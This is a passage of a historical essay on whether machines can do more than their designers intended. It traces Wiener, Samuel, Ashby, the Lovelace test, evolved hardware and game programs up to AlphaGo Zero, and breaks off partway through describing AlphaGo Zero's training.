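Wiener's main example was the checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM, which learned to beat him. A simple game program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights to fit the games it won. The designer still decides which factors it can consider, but Wiener thought that the tactics, and even the detailed weights, showed originality. He also thought that designers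 who programmed this way could not effectively understand many of the steps by which the machine reached its conclusions.

Wiener connected this with tales about magic that grants wishes literally. He wrote that if a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He worried far more about war. People could not train a machine on real nuclear wars, so they would have to train it on war games. If the scoring did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival.

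Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the passages that Today in Science History collects in *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and does not work by magic, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them according to rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

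Samuel's place on this side of the argument is surprising, since his own program could beat him, but he and Wiener had little reason to disagree about what the program did. They could both be right, because Samuel was saying where the machine's behaviour came from, while Wiener was asking whether anyone could foresee it or stop it in time. In the bottle factory, every order for more glass might be a subsidiary intention that followed correctly from the owner's instruction to maximise production, but knowing this would not save the owner from bankruptcy.

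Samuel may also have conceded more than he wanted with the phrase "subsidiary intentions." If a program works out an intermediate aim that the programmer never thought of, it has produced something the programmer did not put in as such. Samuel could answer that the programmer put in the rules for deriving it. That is true, but in the same way as the point about Turing's number program. Samuel's choice between magic and mechanical people is also less awkward than he made it sound. Many people think that human thought is a physical process, and they can accept that nothing comes out of a machine except what its instructions and experience put in, and add that the same is true of a person.

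Samuel remained confident that machines had no will of their own, however much they could achieve. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and said that machines ought, in all justice, to take over some problems that still seemed to need human intelligence. In comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and complained that people who took Wiener's side blamed the computer for human failings. In the same comments, he admitted that computers had gone much further in handling information than Wiener once expected, and predicted that they would soon take over other work that people had thought only humans could do.

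### True, but what follows?

Wiener had also compared machines to slaves. He wrote that people want a slave to be intelligent enough to help them and also completely obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. He thought that clever Greek philosophers must often have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them.

Around the same time, Paul Armer, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, took up the idea of the computer as an obedient slave. On this view, the machine merely carries out orders, so any intelligence in the result must belong to the person who gave them. That conclusion does not follow from obedience alone. If a shipowner who can't navigate orders a captain to sail to Lisbon, the skill that gets the ship there is still the captain's.

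But the captain brings skills that the owner did not supply, while a programmer has to tell the machine how to proceed as well as where to go. If the instructions contain all the skill, the credit seems to belong to the person who wrote them. That describes a program for calculating pi reasonably well, but it is much less accurate for a program that learns, because its instructions are a method for acquiring a skill that the programmer may not have.

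Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, agreed that a computer can do only what its program makes it do. He thought this was obviously true, but that none of the usual conclusions followed from it. Similarly, a person can do only what heredity and experience have made them able to do, but nobody takes this as proof that Mozart's parents and teachers could have written his operas.

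Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*, identified the slogan's hidden assumption more exactly, as the belief that the programmer could do the same processing in their head. Very few sizable programs meet that condition. Turing could have worked through his thousand-unit program on paper, but hardly anyone could keep all of it in mind. The programmer of a learning program would need its adjusted weights to reproduce its current choice, and would have to go through all the earlier games to reproduce those weights.

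The slogan that a machine does only what it is told fails as an argument. People use it to reassure others or to belittle the machine, but it works for either purpose only if the programmer could, in practice, have done the work or at least foreseen the result. The reasoning behind the slogan supports only the claim that the programmer could have done so in principle.

### The Lovelace test

In 2001 three AI researchers, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci, tried to turn the objection into a test that a machine could pass. They set it out in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). As Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, summarises it, an artificial agent passes if:

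- it produces some output;
- the output results from processes that the agent could repeat;
- the agent's designer cannot explain how it produced the output.

The requirement that the agent could repeat the process rules out lucky accidents, such as the malfunctions that Samuel excluded. The requirement about the designer's explanation matters most, but it is hard to apply without saying what counts as an explanation. If the designer may take unlimited time and simply list every step, no program can pass, for the same reasons that the old claim is true in principle. Many ordinary programs might pass, including some that are merely badly written, if the designer has only an afternoon and must give an account another person could understand.

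Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, thought the original test set no clear or measurable parameters, according to R&D World. In 2014 he proposed a replacement, Lovelace 2.0, in which a human judge chooses a type of work, such as a story or a picture, and a set of requirements for it. The machine passes if its work satisfies the judge and a referee agrees that the task was realistic for an average person. This test is much easier to run, but it no longer involves the designer, so a machine could pass even if its designer had planned every word. It tests whether a machine can do what an average person can do, rather than whether it can do more than its maker told it to.

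Gajewska's own experiment is further from the original question. She asked 46 Polish master's students in cognitive or computer science to tell images made by the AI system DALL-E 2 from human paintings, and in some conditions they did no better than chance. She took the AI images from those that OpenAI, the system's maker, had chosen to post on social media, so they were probably better than its typical output. Even with a random sample, the students' guesses would not show whether DALL-E 2's engineers could explain a picture. Gajewska also credits Lovelace with the view that a machine is not intelligent unless it can create something new, but in her sentence about originating, Lovelace was describing what one planned machine could do, not setting a condition for intelligence.

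Current language models look like strong candidates to pass the original test. Their engineers can record every multiplication behind a sentence, and can repeat the run if they save the random numbers, but they often can't explain why the model produced those words rather than others. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) separate two questions that passing the test would not distinguish. They argue that agents built on language models are creative if creativity is judged by the output, though not in its most sophisticated forms. If creativity also depends on the process behind the output, and on its personal and social side, they say the agents still lack important parts of it.

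A pass on the original test would also depend as much on the engineers as on the model. A model that passes today would fail next year if researchers had found a good way to explain its outputs by then, even if the model itself hadn't changed, and a program that had failed might pass if its engineers lost their notes.

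## Ashby's argument that selection can be amplified, 1952 to 1956

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and leading figure in early cybernetics, seems to have been the first to argue at length that a machine can do more than its designer could. He raised the question in March 1952 at the ninth Macy conference, one of a series of small meetings where engineers, mathematicians and biologists discussed feedback and control. He published a paper on it that May. Turing had answered Lovelace two years earlier by pointing out that machines can surprise people and can learn. Ashby asked where any extra ability could come from if the designer had not put it there.

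In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, Ashby (1952) used chess to examine whether a machine can show more design than its designer gave it. People who argue for the existence of God from the intricacy of living things take it as self-evident that it cannot. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter in a 1981 collection of Ashby's papers, summarises his reply that a machine can eventually show more design than its designer put in, provided it can use information from its own experience. On this view, its true designer is both the person who built it and the environment that supplied the information.

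Ashby accepted much of the old claim. He could have agreed with Samuel's 1960 statement that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Ashby denied only that everything put in must come from the designer.

### Looking no further ahead than the designer

At the conference, Ashby set aside machines that win by brute power of analysis. Newman's routine for working through chess to the end would beat anybody, but only because it looks further ahead. Ashby therefore limited the machine to the designer's lookahead, so if the designer can see three moves ahead, the machine may see only three. The game is usually still undecided at that point, so the machine has to judge which positions are promising. Ashby wanted to know whether its judgements could become better than any the designer was able to give it.

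Ashby's mechanism has two parts, a random source that supplies candidate rules and a way to select among them by their results. Suppose each rule is a set of weights for a chess program, like the weights in Samuel's checkers program. The designer is a mediocre player who doesn't know the best weights. The machine repeatedly draws a set at random, plays some games with it, and keeps it if it does better than the best set so far. After enough games, the machine will probably have a better set than the designer would have chosen, and the designer needs to know only the rules of chess and how to count wins.

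The information about which weights are good comes from the games. Each win or loss provides at most one bit, and it is unreliable evidence because a bad rule sometimes wins. Telling a rule that wins 55 per cent of the time from one that wins 50 per cent takes roughly 400 games, so testing a thousand rules to that standard takes 400,000. At an hour a game, a person would need 200 working years, although no single game would be harder than the ones the designer already plays.

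That calculation also reveals a gap in Ashby's restriction, which stops the machine from analysing more deeply during a game but lets it play far more games than any person while it learns. A program that obeys the restriction, as some later game programs have, may therefore judge better because of its speed. This objection is weaker than it may seem, because people also acquire judgement from experience, and we don't discount a chess player's skill because it came from playing many games.

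### What randomness contributes

Two engineers at the conference, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that randomness adds no information and that a systematic search would do as well.

They were right about information, but Ashby's argument still holds. A thousand random sets of weights contain no knowledge of chess, and choosing one before any games are played is a guess. The games supply the knowledge, because which sets win depends on how chess works and how the opponents play. A machine that plays only its mediocre designer may learn little more than how to beat a mediocre player. In his 1961 paper *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby himself wrote that people and computers can both select better than chance only by receiving and processing information.

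The objection about systematic search is also largely correct. If one rule in a thousand is any good, drawing at random with repeats takes a thousand tries on average, while going down a list takes about 500. Random drawing protects against an unlucky order, such as a list with all the good rules at the end. Ashby reached a similar view in 1953, according to an index to his notebooks, *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, when he noted that the brain can do no better than search at random if its environment has no regularities to exploit. But a machine that went methodically through every set of weights would also find rules that the designer could not have chosen, so the designer's argument fails even where systematic search is better.

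Ashby probably cared about randomness because it answers the critic who says that every candidate rule came from the designer. If the candidates come from electrical noise, nobody can say that the designer thought of them. But Ashby hardly needed the noise to make this point, because a person who writes a routine to print every whole number in order has not thought of each number either.

### Choosing what will do the choosing

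Four years later, in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby generalised the argument. He asked whether people of ordinary ability could build a machine to solve problems beyond any human intellect. He was thinking particularly of social and economic problems, because he thought people had built a civilisation they no longer understood. Looking for a genius would not help much, since few people had scored over 150 on intelligence tests and nobody had scored over 200.

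Ashby first treated every answer as a selection from a set of possibilities. He used the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 to show that producing the possibilities is easy. The equation has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 letters and signs, 73 binary digits are enough to specify it. Molecules in the air swerve left or right after each collision. If left stands for 0 and right for 1, by his calculation the molecules in a single cubic centimetre produce the equation's digits more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might also write the equation, but would just as readily write that the sum is 2. Ashby thought that a child who learns mathematics becomes less productive and more selective, and that people admire geniuses for the wrong thing, since their real achievement is in what they reject.

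If answering is selecting, the old claim becomes a claim about selection. As Ashby stated it, a device can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can do no more than the designer can. He compared this to what medieval engineers must often have said about levers and pulleys, that no machine worked by a man could give out more work than he put in.

A man shovelling coal into a factory furnace can release far more energy than he expends without breaking any law of physics. Lifting a kilogram of coal by a metre takes about 10 joules, and burning it releases about 25 million. Energy is conserved both when he lifts the coal and when the coal burns and drives the engine. The amplification is possible because the two stages have separate supplies of energy, and the small one sets off the large one.

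Ashby proposed doing the same with selection. A gardener who chooses a sieve determines which stones will be removed, without picking out any by hand. The directors of a company appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the staff. Both are examples of *selection amplification*, in which a small choice sets up a process that makes a much larger one.

He measured the gain with a telephone call. Ashby needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of one from two, which is one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000. The size of a selection in bits is the number of times you have to halve the set to get down to one item, or the logarithm of its size to base 2:

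log₂ 2 = 1

log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6

A one-bit choice has therefore determined a 15.6-bit choice. They have both selected Green, but from sets of very different sizes.

The other 14.6 bits came from a selection Ashby had made before he picked up the telephone, presumably when he first heard of the two plumbers he knew. Narrowing 50,000 subscribers to two is a selection of one part in 25,000, which is 14.6 bits. The directory's compilers had matched the names to the numbers, and Ashby could have looked up the number himself in a minute. The example shows that a small choice can direct a large one, but not that the second chooser is more capable than the first. The personnel manager is a better example of a more capable second chooser, because a good one may be able to spot a talented chemist when none of the directors could.

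### Selection by equilibrium

Ashby still had to explain how a machine could make the large selection without a secretary or a manager inside it. He proposed connecting the system with the problem, such as a national economy, to a solver, so that each affects the other. The combined system can rest only when both parts are at rest, so each part can prevent the other from staying in a resting state. The designer builds the solver so that it can rest only when the economy meets the designer's conditions. Until then, the solver keeps disturbing the economy.

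His sample conditions were fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and at least £500 a year for every family. The designer must be able to state these conditions and measure whether they hold, but doesn't need to know which policies would bring them about. If the combined system settles, it must have found policies that do.

Ashby proved this as a theorem. The proof is short because the theorem establishes only that any permanent state the system reaches will satisfy the conditions, not that the system will ever reach one. For that, Ashby relied on a general tendency of systems to run down to equilibrium. He compared this to an engineer using the rise of entropy, a measure of disorder, to lift ore out of a mine. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook about his work, points out that he overstated the tendency toward equilibrium in his book *Design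 for a Brain*, since some physical systems wander indefinitely through nearly all the states available to them.

Ashby had already built a small machine of this kind, the homeostat. It had four boxes of electrical components, each with a needle, and each box affected the others. The machine was meant to keep all four needles steady near the centre. If somebody changed the connections and the needles swung away, a second mechanism replaced the settings inside the boxes with others taken from a table of random numbers, and kept doing so until the needles settled. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings without working out which would succeed under any particular disturbance. He called the machine "ultrastable" because it could restore its own stability by changing how its parts behaved.

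Ashby was unsure for a while whether this counted as amplification. According to the index to his notebooks, he concluded in 1953 that the homeostat does not amplify, then reversed this in 1954. By his 1956 measure it does amplify, because it picks one combination from 300,000, an 18-bit selection that he did not make himself. The homeostat demonstrated the mechanism, but Ashby could have made the same selection without it. At ten seconds a setting, he could have tried every combination by hand in about five months of full-time work.

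In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky praised Ashby's discussion of search but thought ultrastability was little more than a machine's ability "to search until something stops it". This seems right as a description of the homeostat, which learned nothing from a near miss because each new combination was as random as the last. Such a search could solve hard problems only if it finished in a reasonable time, and the second half of Ashby's paper is about whether it could.

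### A thousand components

Ashby began with a chess position in which ten White and ten Black pieces could each move to one of six squares, and a machine had to consider two moves by each side. He counted 6<sup>40</sup> possibilities, which would take nearly a billion billion years to examine at a million a second. This figure is far too high because it lets all ten pieces on a side move at once. Only one piece moves in a turn, so a player has about 60 moves to choose from, and there are about 60<sup>4</sup>, or 13 million, sequences of four moves. The machine would finish in 13 seconds. Ashby did warn that his estimate was a crude upper bound, but he meant the search as an example of a hopeless one, and it is hopeless only because of this error in counting.

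Ashby makes the same point with a second example. Suppose an answer has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. Testing every combination would take 100<sup>1000</sup> tests, or 10<sup>2000</sup>. At one test a second, that is about 10<sup>1993</sup> years. A device that made a million tests every microsecond would still need about 10<sup>1981</sup> years, which Ashby called practically no change. But if the machine can settle each component separately, it needs only a hundred tests for each, or 100,000 in all, which would take a little over a day at one test a second.

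A lock with a thousand dials shows the difference. If it gives no sign until every dial is right, nobody will ever open it by trial and error. If each dial clicks when it reaches the correct number, anyone can open it in a couple of weeks, even taking ten seconds over each position. So the difficulty depends both on the components and on whether parts of an answer can be tested separately.

Neither extreme gives a machine much advantage over its designer, because a patient person can do 100,000 tests and no machine can do 10<sup>2000</sup>. The interesting problems are in between. Suppose the thousand components fall into 250 groups of four, and the right value of each component depends only on the other three in its group. Each group has 100<sup>4</sup> combinations, so the whole job takes 25 billion tests.

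| How the components depend on each other | Tests | Person, ten seconds a test | Machine, a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100,000 | 12 days | 0.0001 seconds |
| Within groups of four | 25 billion | 7,900 years | 25 seconds |
| Each on all the others | 10<sup>2000</sup> | about 10<sup>1994</sup> years | about 10<sup>1984</sup> years |

The machine is ten billion times as fast as the person. When every component depends on every other, this speed lets it handle only five more components than the person can, because each added component multiplies the work by 100, and 100<sup>5</sup> is ten billion. Speed therefore takes a machine well beyond its designer only on problems that come in pieces or that somebody has broken into pieces, and only when each piece is too big for a person but small enough for the machine.

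Ashby thought that many real problems are like this, and listed other ways to shorten a search. A machine can search in a model instead of in the world, as the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams did when they worked out on paper where to look for Neptune. His economic solver would have to do this, because if each trial meant running a country for a year, even the homeostat's 300,000 combinations would take 300,000 years. Relations between the components also help. Four separate objects can move and turn in 24 independent ways, but the four legs of a chair can do so in only six because they are joined. Continuity helps too, because when a small change in the answer makes only a small change in its quality, a few samples show which way to go. Ashby thought chess was unusual, and so a misleading test for a mechanical brain, because moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a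 position.

Finding one combination among 10<sup>2000</sup> would take at least 6,644 tests, or just under two hours at one test a second, if each test could rule out half of the remaining possibilities. But for most hard problems, nobody knows which tests would do that.

Ashby admitted that he had not shown that economic problems divide up conveniently. His own examples are discouraging, because the best ratio of coal to oil, the amount to invest in heavy industry, and the wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers all affect one another. His better evidence came from engineering. The mathematician Claude Shannon had calculated how many switching elements a circuit needs to be able to carry out any logical function, and the number was impractically high. Practical circuits stay small because the functions engineers want are much simpler than most possible functions. Minsky cited the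 same result, and suggested that useful machines avoid the problem because people build them out of functions that have already proved useful.

### Circuits and antennas that nobody drew

Minsky also explained what the homeostat lacked. He argued that a machine that can tell which of two attempts is better has no advantage over one that tests everything, unless it can use the comparison to choose its next attempt. To do that, it needs a way to tell which untried answers resemble the good ones. It can then improve its answers in small steps, and the effort of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of components. The method fails if most small changes make no difference and a few make a huge one, and Minsky thought that many difficult problems were like this.

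Later engineers made considerable progress by combining random variation with small steps. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a chip whose wiring can be changed by loading new settings into its memory. He wanted a circuit that gave one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. It had to do this with 100 logic cells and no clock, which many people told him was impossible. Each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, while the tones repeat only every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second.

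The settings for the 100 cells took 1,800 bits, which allows about 10<sup>542</sup> different circuits. Thompson began with 50 random ones, and none could do the task. A computer loaded each onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored how far apart its average outputs were for the two frequencies. It copied the best circuit unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining the settings of high scorers and altering two or three bits in each. The output looked right after 3,500 generations, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

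That is 250,000 tests, slightly fewer than the homeostat had settings. The same number of random draws from 10<sup>542</sup> possibilities would have been useless, but these tests were enough because the score rewarded partial success and each generation kept most of what had worked in the one before.

Only 32 of the cells mattered, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. He wrote that an engineer designing such a circuit on paper would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon on the chip. Engineers normally avoid this by dividing circuits into parts and restricting how the parts interact. The circuit also complicates the idea that a person could always reproduce a program's output by hand. The 1,800 bits are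 easy to copy, but someone working through them as a diagram of ideal logic gates would leave out effects that the circuit depends on.

The result was less robust than a conventional design. It worked perfectly only over the range of about 10°C to which the chip had been exposed during the run. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, but another 100 generations restored it.

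NASA used a similar method to design small antennas for the three satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. A contractor had designed one by conventional means. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used evolutionary software to generate bent-wire antennas and score them in simulation. On a mock-up of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38 per cent efficiency, two evolved antennas achieved 93 per cent, and one of each achieved 80 per cent. The evolved design took about three person-months of work and the conventional one about five. When the mission's orbit changed, the team produced a new antenna in less than a month, and it was launched on 22 March 2006.

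This is good evidence that variation and selection can outdo a competent designer in practice, though it compares the software with one contractor's design and not with the best people could have done. According to an archived NASA page, one reason for the software's advantage is that nearby metal changes how an antenna performs, and the software could design the antenna as if it were already bolted to the spacecraft, which is hard for people to do.

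### Who chose the test?

A critic can still say that the designer chose the test of success. Thompson decided which tones to tell apart, and NASA's engineers decided what counted as a good antenna. Ashby accepted that the designer always makes the first selection, by saying what the machine should look for.

This is a weak defence of the old claim, because recognising a good answer often takes much less ability than finding one, as with Cole's factors of 2<sup>67</sup> − 1. A beginner who knows what checkmate is can tell which of two chess programs won. The designer of a chess program doesn't even have to invent the test, because it is part of the rules.

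The critic has a stronger point about how much work goes into a usable test. Thompson first scored circuits only by whether their output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, and those experiments failed. He then found that circuits that merely copied the input to the output could score slightly above zero, and that evolution would get stuck on them, so he adjusted the formula until they scored zero. He remarked that developing a suitable test can itself be a hard problem. Linden and colleagues weighted the signal strength at each angle separately, with weights from 0.05 to 4. They also ruled out branching wires, which had proved difficult to make accurately, and abandoned their first four-armed shape because its symmetry left a dead spot directly overhead. A fair account of the results has to include how much of the designers' knowledge went into the search before it started.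 Mathematicians later found ways to measure the information in a program, but nobody has a standard way to divide the credit for a design between the search process and the people who set the test.

A mistake in the test causes the same problem as the order to Wiener's bottle factory. Ashby's economic solver would come to rest just as readily if the government got unemployment below 100,000 by conscripting all the unemployed, since none of his three conditions rules that out.

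## Programs that outplay their makers, from checkers to Go, 1959 to 2025

Board games make it unusually easy to compare a program with its designer, since the two can play each other and the rules decide who wins. But the result alone doesn't show why a program won. It may have looked further ahead than its designer, judged positions better, or just avoided the mistakes people make when tired, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it. Ashby was interested only in better judgement, so he had limited his imaginary chess machine to looking no further ahead than its designer.

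### Looking ahead and scoring

Most game programs search the positions that could arise over the next few moves and score them with an evaluation function, which rates a position without playing it out. The simplest evaluation function for checkers counts the pieces on each side.

Suppose the machine has three possible moves, and the opponent has three replies to each. The evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions, and higher scores are better for the machine:

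| Machine's move | Scores after the three replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +5, +9 | +3 |
| B | −2, +8, +12 | −2 |
| C | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |

The best position on the list scores +12, but the machine can reach it only if the opponent cooperates. If it plays B, a sensible opponent will choose the reply that leads to −2. The machine should therefore compare the lowest score each move can lead to, and play A. In a deeper tree, it applies the same method, which programmers call minimax, by working up from the bottom and taking the highest score when it is to move and the lowest when the opponent is.

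The program needs only five of the nine scores. Once it has calculated that A guarantees at least +3, the −2 is enough to reject B, whatever the other two replies lead to, and the +1 rules out C in the same way. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the value of the best move. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II-Recent Progress* (1967), Samuel worked out the saving for a tree with eight moves at every turn. Looking ten turns ahead would take about a billion positions and more than 1,000 hours on his computer, but ideal pruning would cut this to about 66,000 positions and five minutes.

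Search and evaluation can partly replace each other. A machine that could search to the end of every game would need only to recognise a win, a loss or a draw, while one with a perfect evaluation function would need to look only one move ahead. All practical programs are somewhere in between. Improvement that comes from evaluation is stronger evidence against the old claim that a program can do no more than its designer could.

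### Samuel's two ways of learning

Arthur Samuel chose checkers because its rules are simpler than those of chess, which let him concentrate on learning. He estimated that exploring every path through the game would involve 10<sup>40</sup> choices, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three billion choices a second. His program usually had about thirty seconds for a move. It looked at least three turns ahead, and up to twenty when captures were available.

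Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, tested two ways for a checkers program to improve. In one, rote learning, the program saved each position it met along with its score from a three-turn search. If a later search ended at a saved position, the stored score already accounted for three further turns, so the program was in effect looking six turns ahead. The program saved this new score too, which could extend a later search to nine turns.

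Samuel found that the program also needed what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, nearly every move leads to a position that the program scores as winning, so the scores don't favor moves that bring the win closer. He solved this by reducing the score slightly for every turn it was passed back up the search tree, which made a quick win worth more than a slow one.

After many games, the memory held about 53,000 positions. The program opened well and recognised most won and lost endings early, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a rather better than average novice, and estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to play the middle game significantly better. Rote learning deepened the search but didn't change how the program judged an unfamiliar position, so it couldn't have satisfied Ashby.

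The second method changed how the program scored positions. Samuel listed 38 features of a position, such as how freely the pieces could move, and the program used 16 of them at a time. He did not specify how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad. After each move, the program compared its earlier score for a position with the score from a search one move later. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour.

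The program kept a running score for each feature, between −1 and +1, that recorded how often the feature's sign had agreed with the sign of the correction. It used powers of two to turn these scores into weights. If one feature scored 0.6 and another 0.2, for example, the ratio was three, so the first received 2³, or eight, times the weight of the second. Every so often the program replaced a feature that was doing badly with one from the reserve list.

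This method was somewhat circular, because the program used the same scoring rule to correct its own scores. Samuel relied on the search looking further ahead to reduce the harm done by a crude rule. But he saw that a program could also make its predictions accurate by scoring something irrelevant that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. He prevented this by fixing the value of being ahead in pieces himself. If he had reversed the sign of that value, he wrote, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose all your pieces.

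Samuel had the program practice by playing against itself as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during play while Beta kept its own fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero to get it unstuck.

In the first seven games of the initial test, the program played extremely poorly. Its play improved steadily over the next seven but was still rather bad. Some fairly good amateurs who played it in games 15 to 21 called it "tricky but beatable", and by game 28 it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. It still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

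### Better than Samuel

Samuel's main conclusion was that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program. In his 1967 paper, he described the programmer as "not a very good checker player". The result still counts against the old claim, which compares a program only with its designer.

Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* that Samuel's checkers program consistently beat him, which Samuel put down to its memory, accuracy and speed. Samuel said the program used no information or techniques that a person could not know, and did in seconds a detailed, unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. His explanation fits the familiar exception for large calculations to the claim that a program cannot do more than its designer.

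Samuel's own experiment doesn't fit this explanation very well. The computer was as fast in the first game as in the twenty-eighth, and it used the same basic rules for looking ahead. Its play improved because its weights improved, and Samuel had not supplied them.

Speed helped Samuel's checkers program learn. Ten hours at thirty seconds a move is about 1,200 moves, or 18 games of the length Samuel recorded, which two people could play in a few days. But by his timings, the computer could generate and score roughly 3,000 positions in thirty seconds. If a clerk took ten seconds to score each of the 16 features in a position, scoring all the positions by hand would take about 80 working years, too long for one person's career but possible for three people.

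Samuel supplied the list of features himself. The program could learn which of them mattered more, but he never found a satisfactory way for it to invent its own, and by 1967 he considered this one of its most glaring defects. He had consulted some of the best players in the world, but they were generally unable to explain what they knew in terms he could program. A few useful features had turned up more or less by accident.

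### The game against Nealey

In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, and the game became famous. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* describes Nealey as the state champion and the fourth-ranked player in the country. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a much less flattering account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team behind the checkers program Chinook. Schaeffer writes that Nealey called himself a master, though his tournament results never justified it, and that he did not win the state title until 1966.

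According to Chinook's analysis, the game was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved his last piece off the back row and let the program get a king. Nine moves later the program made a similar mistake, praised in Samuel's published notes as a masterstroke. Nealey could then have drawn, but he missed his chance. He believed the machine had played a perfect ending, and wrote that no human had given him such competition in an endgame since 1954.

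Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two players in the world championship match, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. In 1967 Samuel wrote that it still could not outplay masters. A decade later, an official of the American checkers federation, quoted in Truscott (1985), thought that several thousand ordinary second-class players could beat it easily. Truscott had helped write a rival program at Duke University. The two programs played each other in 1977, and Samuel's *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match* (1977) acknowledged that neither had yet beaten the best human players.

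Many writers reported that computers had solved checkers or become unbeatable at it. Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues (1996) point out in *CHINOOK* that Samuel never made those claims. His program played better than he did but well below the best players. This shows that a program can exceed its designer's own skill, but not that it can outplay everyone the designer might have asked for advice.

### Deep Blue

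Grandmasters helped IBM develop Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked with its engineers for months, and others helped prepare its openings. The designers' slides for the Hot Chips engineering conference describe a plan to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, plus others to address the known weaknesses of computers. The final evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position. People chose these features and set their weights mostly by hand, with some automatic tuning.

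Deep Blue had 30 processors, each with 16 special chess chips, and examined an average of 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts a human player's rate at two a second. In three minutes, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions, which would take a person about 570 years.

Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. In the 1997 match he won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. He lost the sixth in 19 moves after a mistake in the opening, and Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. Six games are too few to prove that it was the stronger player, and IBM retired it without a rematch. But its designers could not have come close to that result themselves, even with Benjamin's help.

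Deep Blue's engineers wrote its evaluation function and understood it. Nearly everything the machine added was search, so it may seem only to have repeated the exception for arithmetic.

The computer's speed advantage over Kasparov, a hundred million to one, let it look only about ten turns further ahead. A chess player has about 35 moves to choose from, and even with ideal pruning, looking one turn further ahead multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 35. Kasparov's judgement of which moves deserved attention made up for nearly all of the computer's advantage, and Schaeffer admired the champions for holding out so long.

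Deep Blue won mostly by calculation, at a task where people since Poe had thought calculation wasn't the main difficulty. After that, the exception for large calculations had to include at least some work that good players do by judgement. Deep Blue's team had told it what to look for, but they could not have found many of its moves without repeating its steps.

### Learning Go from the rules

The approach behind Deep Blue worked poorly for Go. Players try to surround territory by placing black and white stones on a board with 361 points, and they usually have a couple of hundred legal moves to choose from. Nobody could write a good evaluation function for the game. Counting stones is a poor guide to who is winning, and strong players often explain a move only by saying that the shape looks right.

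DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built its Go program AlphaGo using neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. AlphaGo learned first from the games of strong human players and then by playing itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would choose its 37th move in the second game at about one in ten thousand. Commentators first suspected that the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent.

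AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used no human games. Its designers gave it the rules, a network with random settings and a procedure for learning. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. To choose a move during training, the program does the following 1,600 times:

1. Start from the current position and follow the tree of moves already explored, favouring moves that have done well so far and moves that the network likes but the search has seldom tried.
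2. On reaching a new position, ask the network for its move probabilities and its estimate of the result.
3. Add that estimate to the record of every move along the path.

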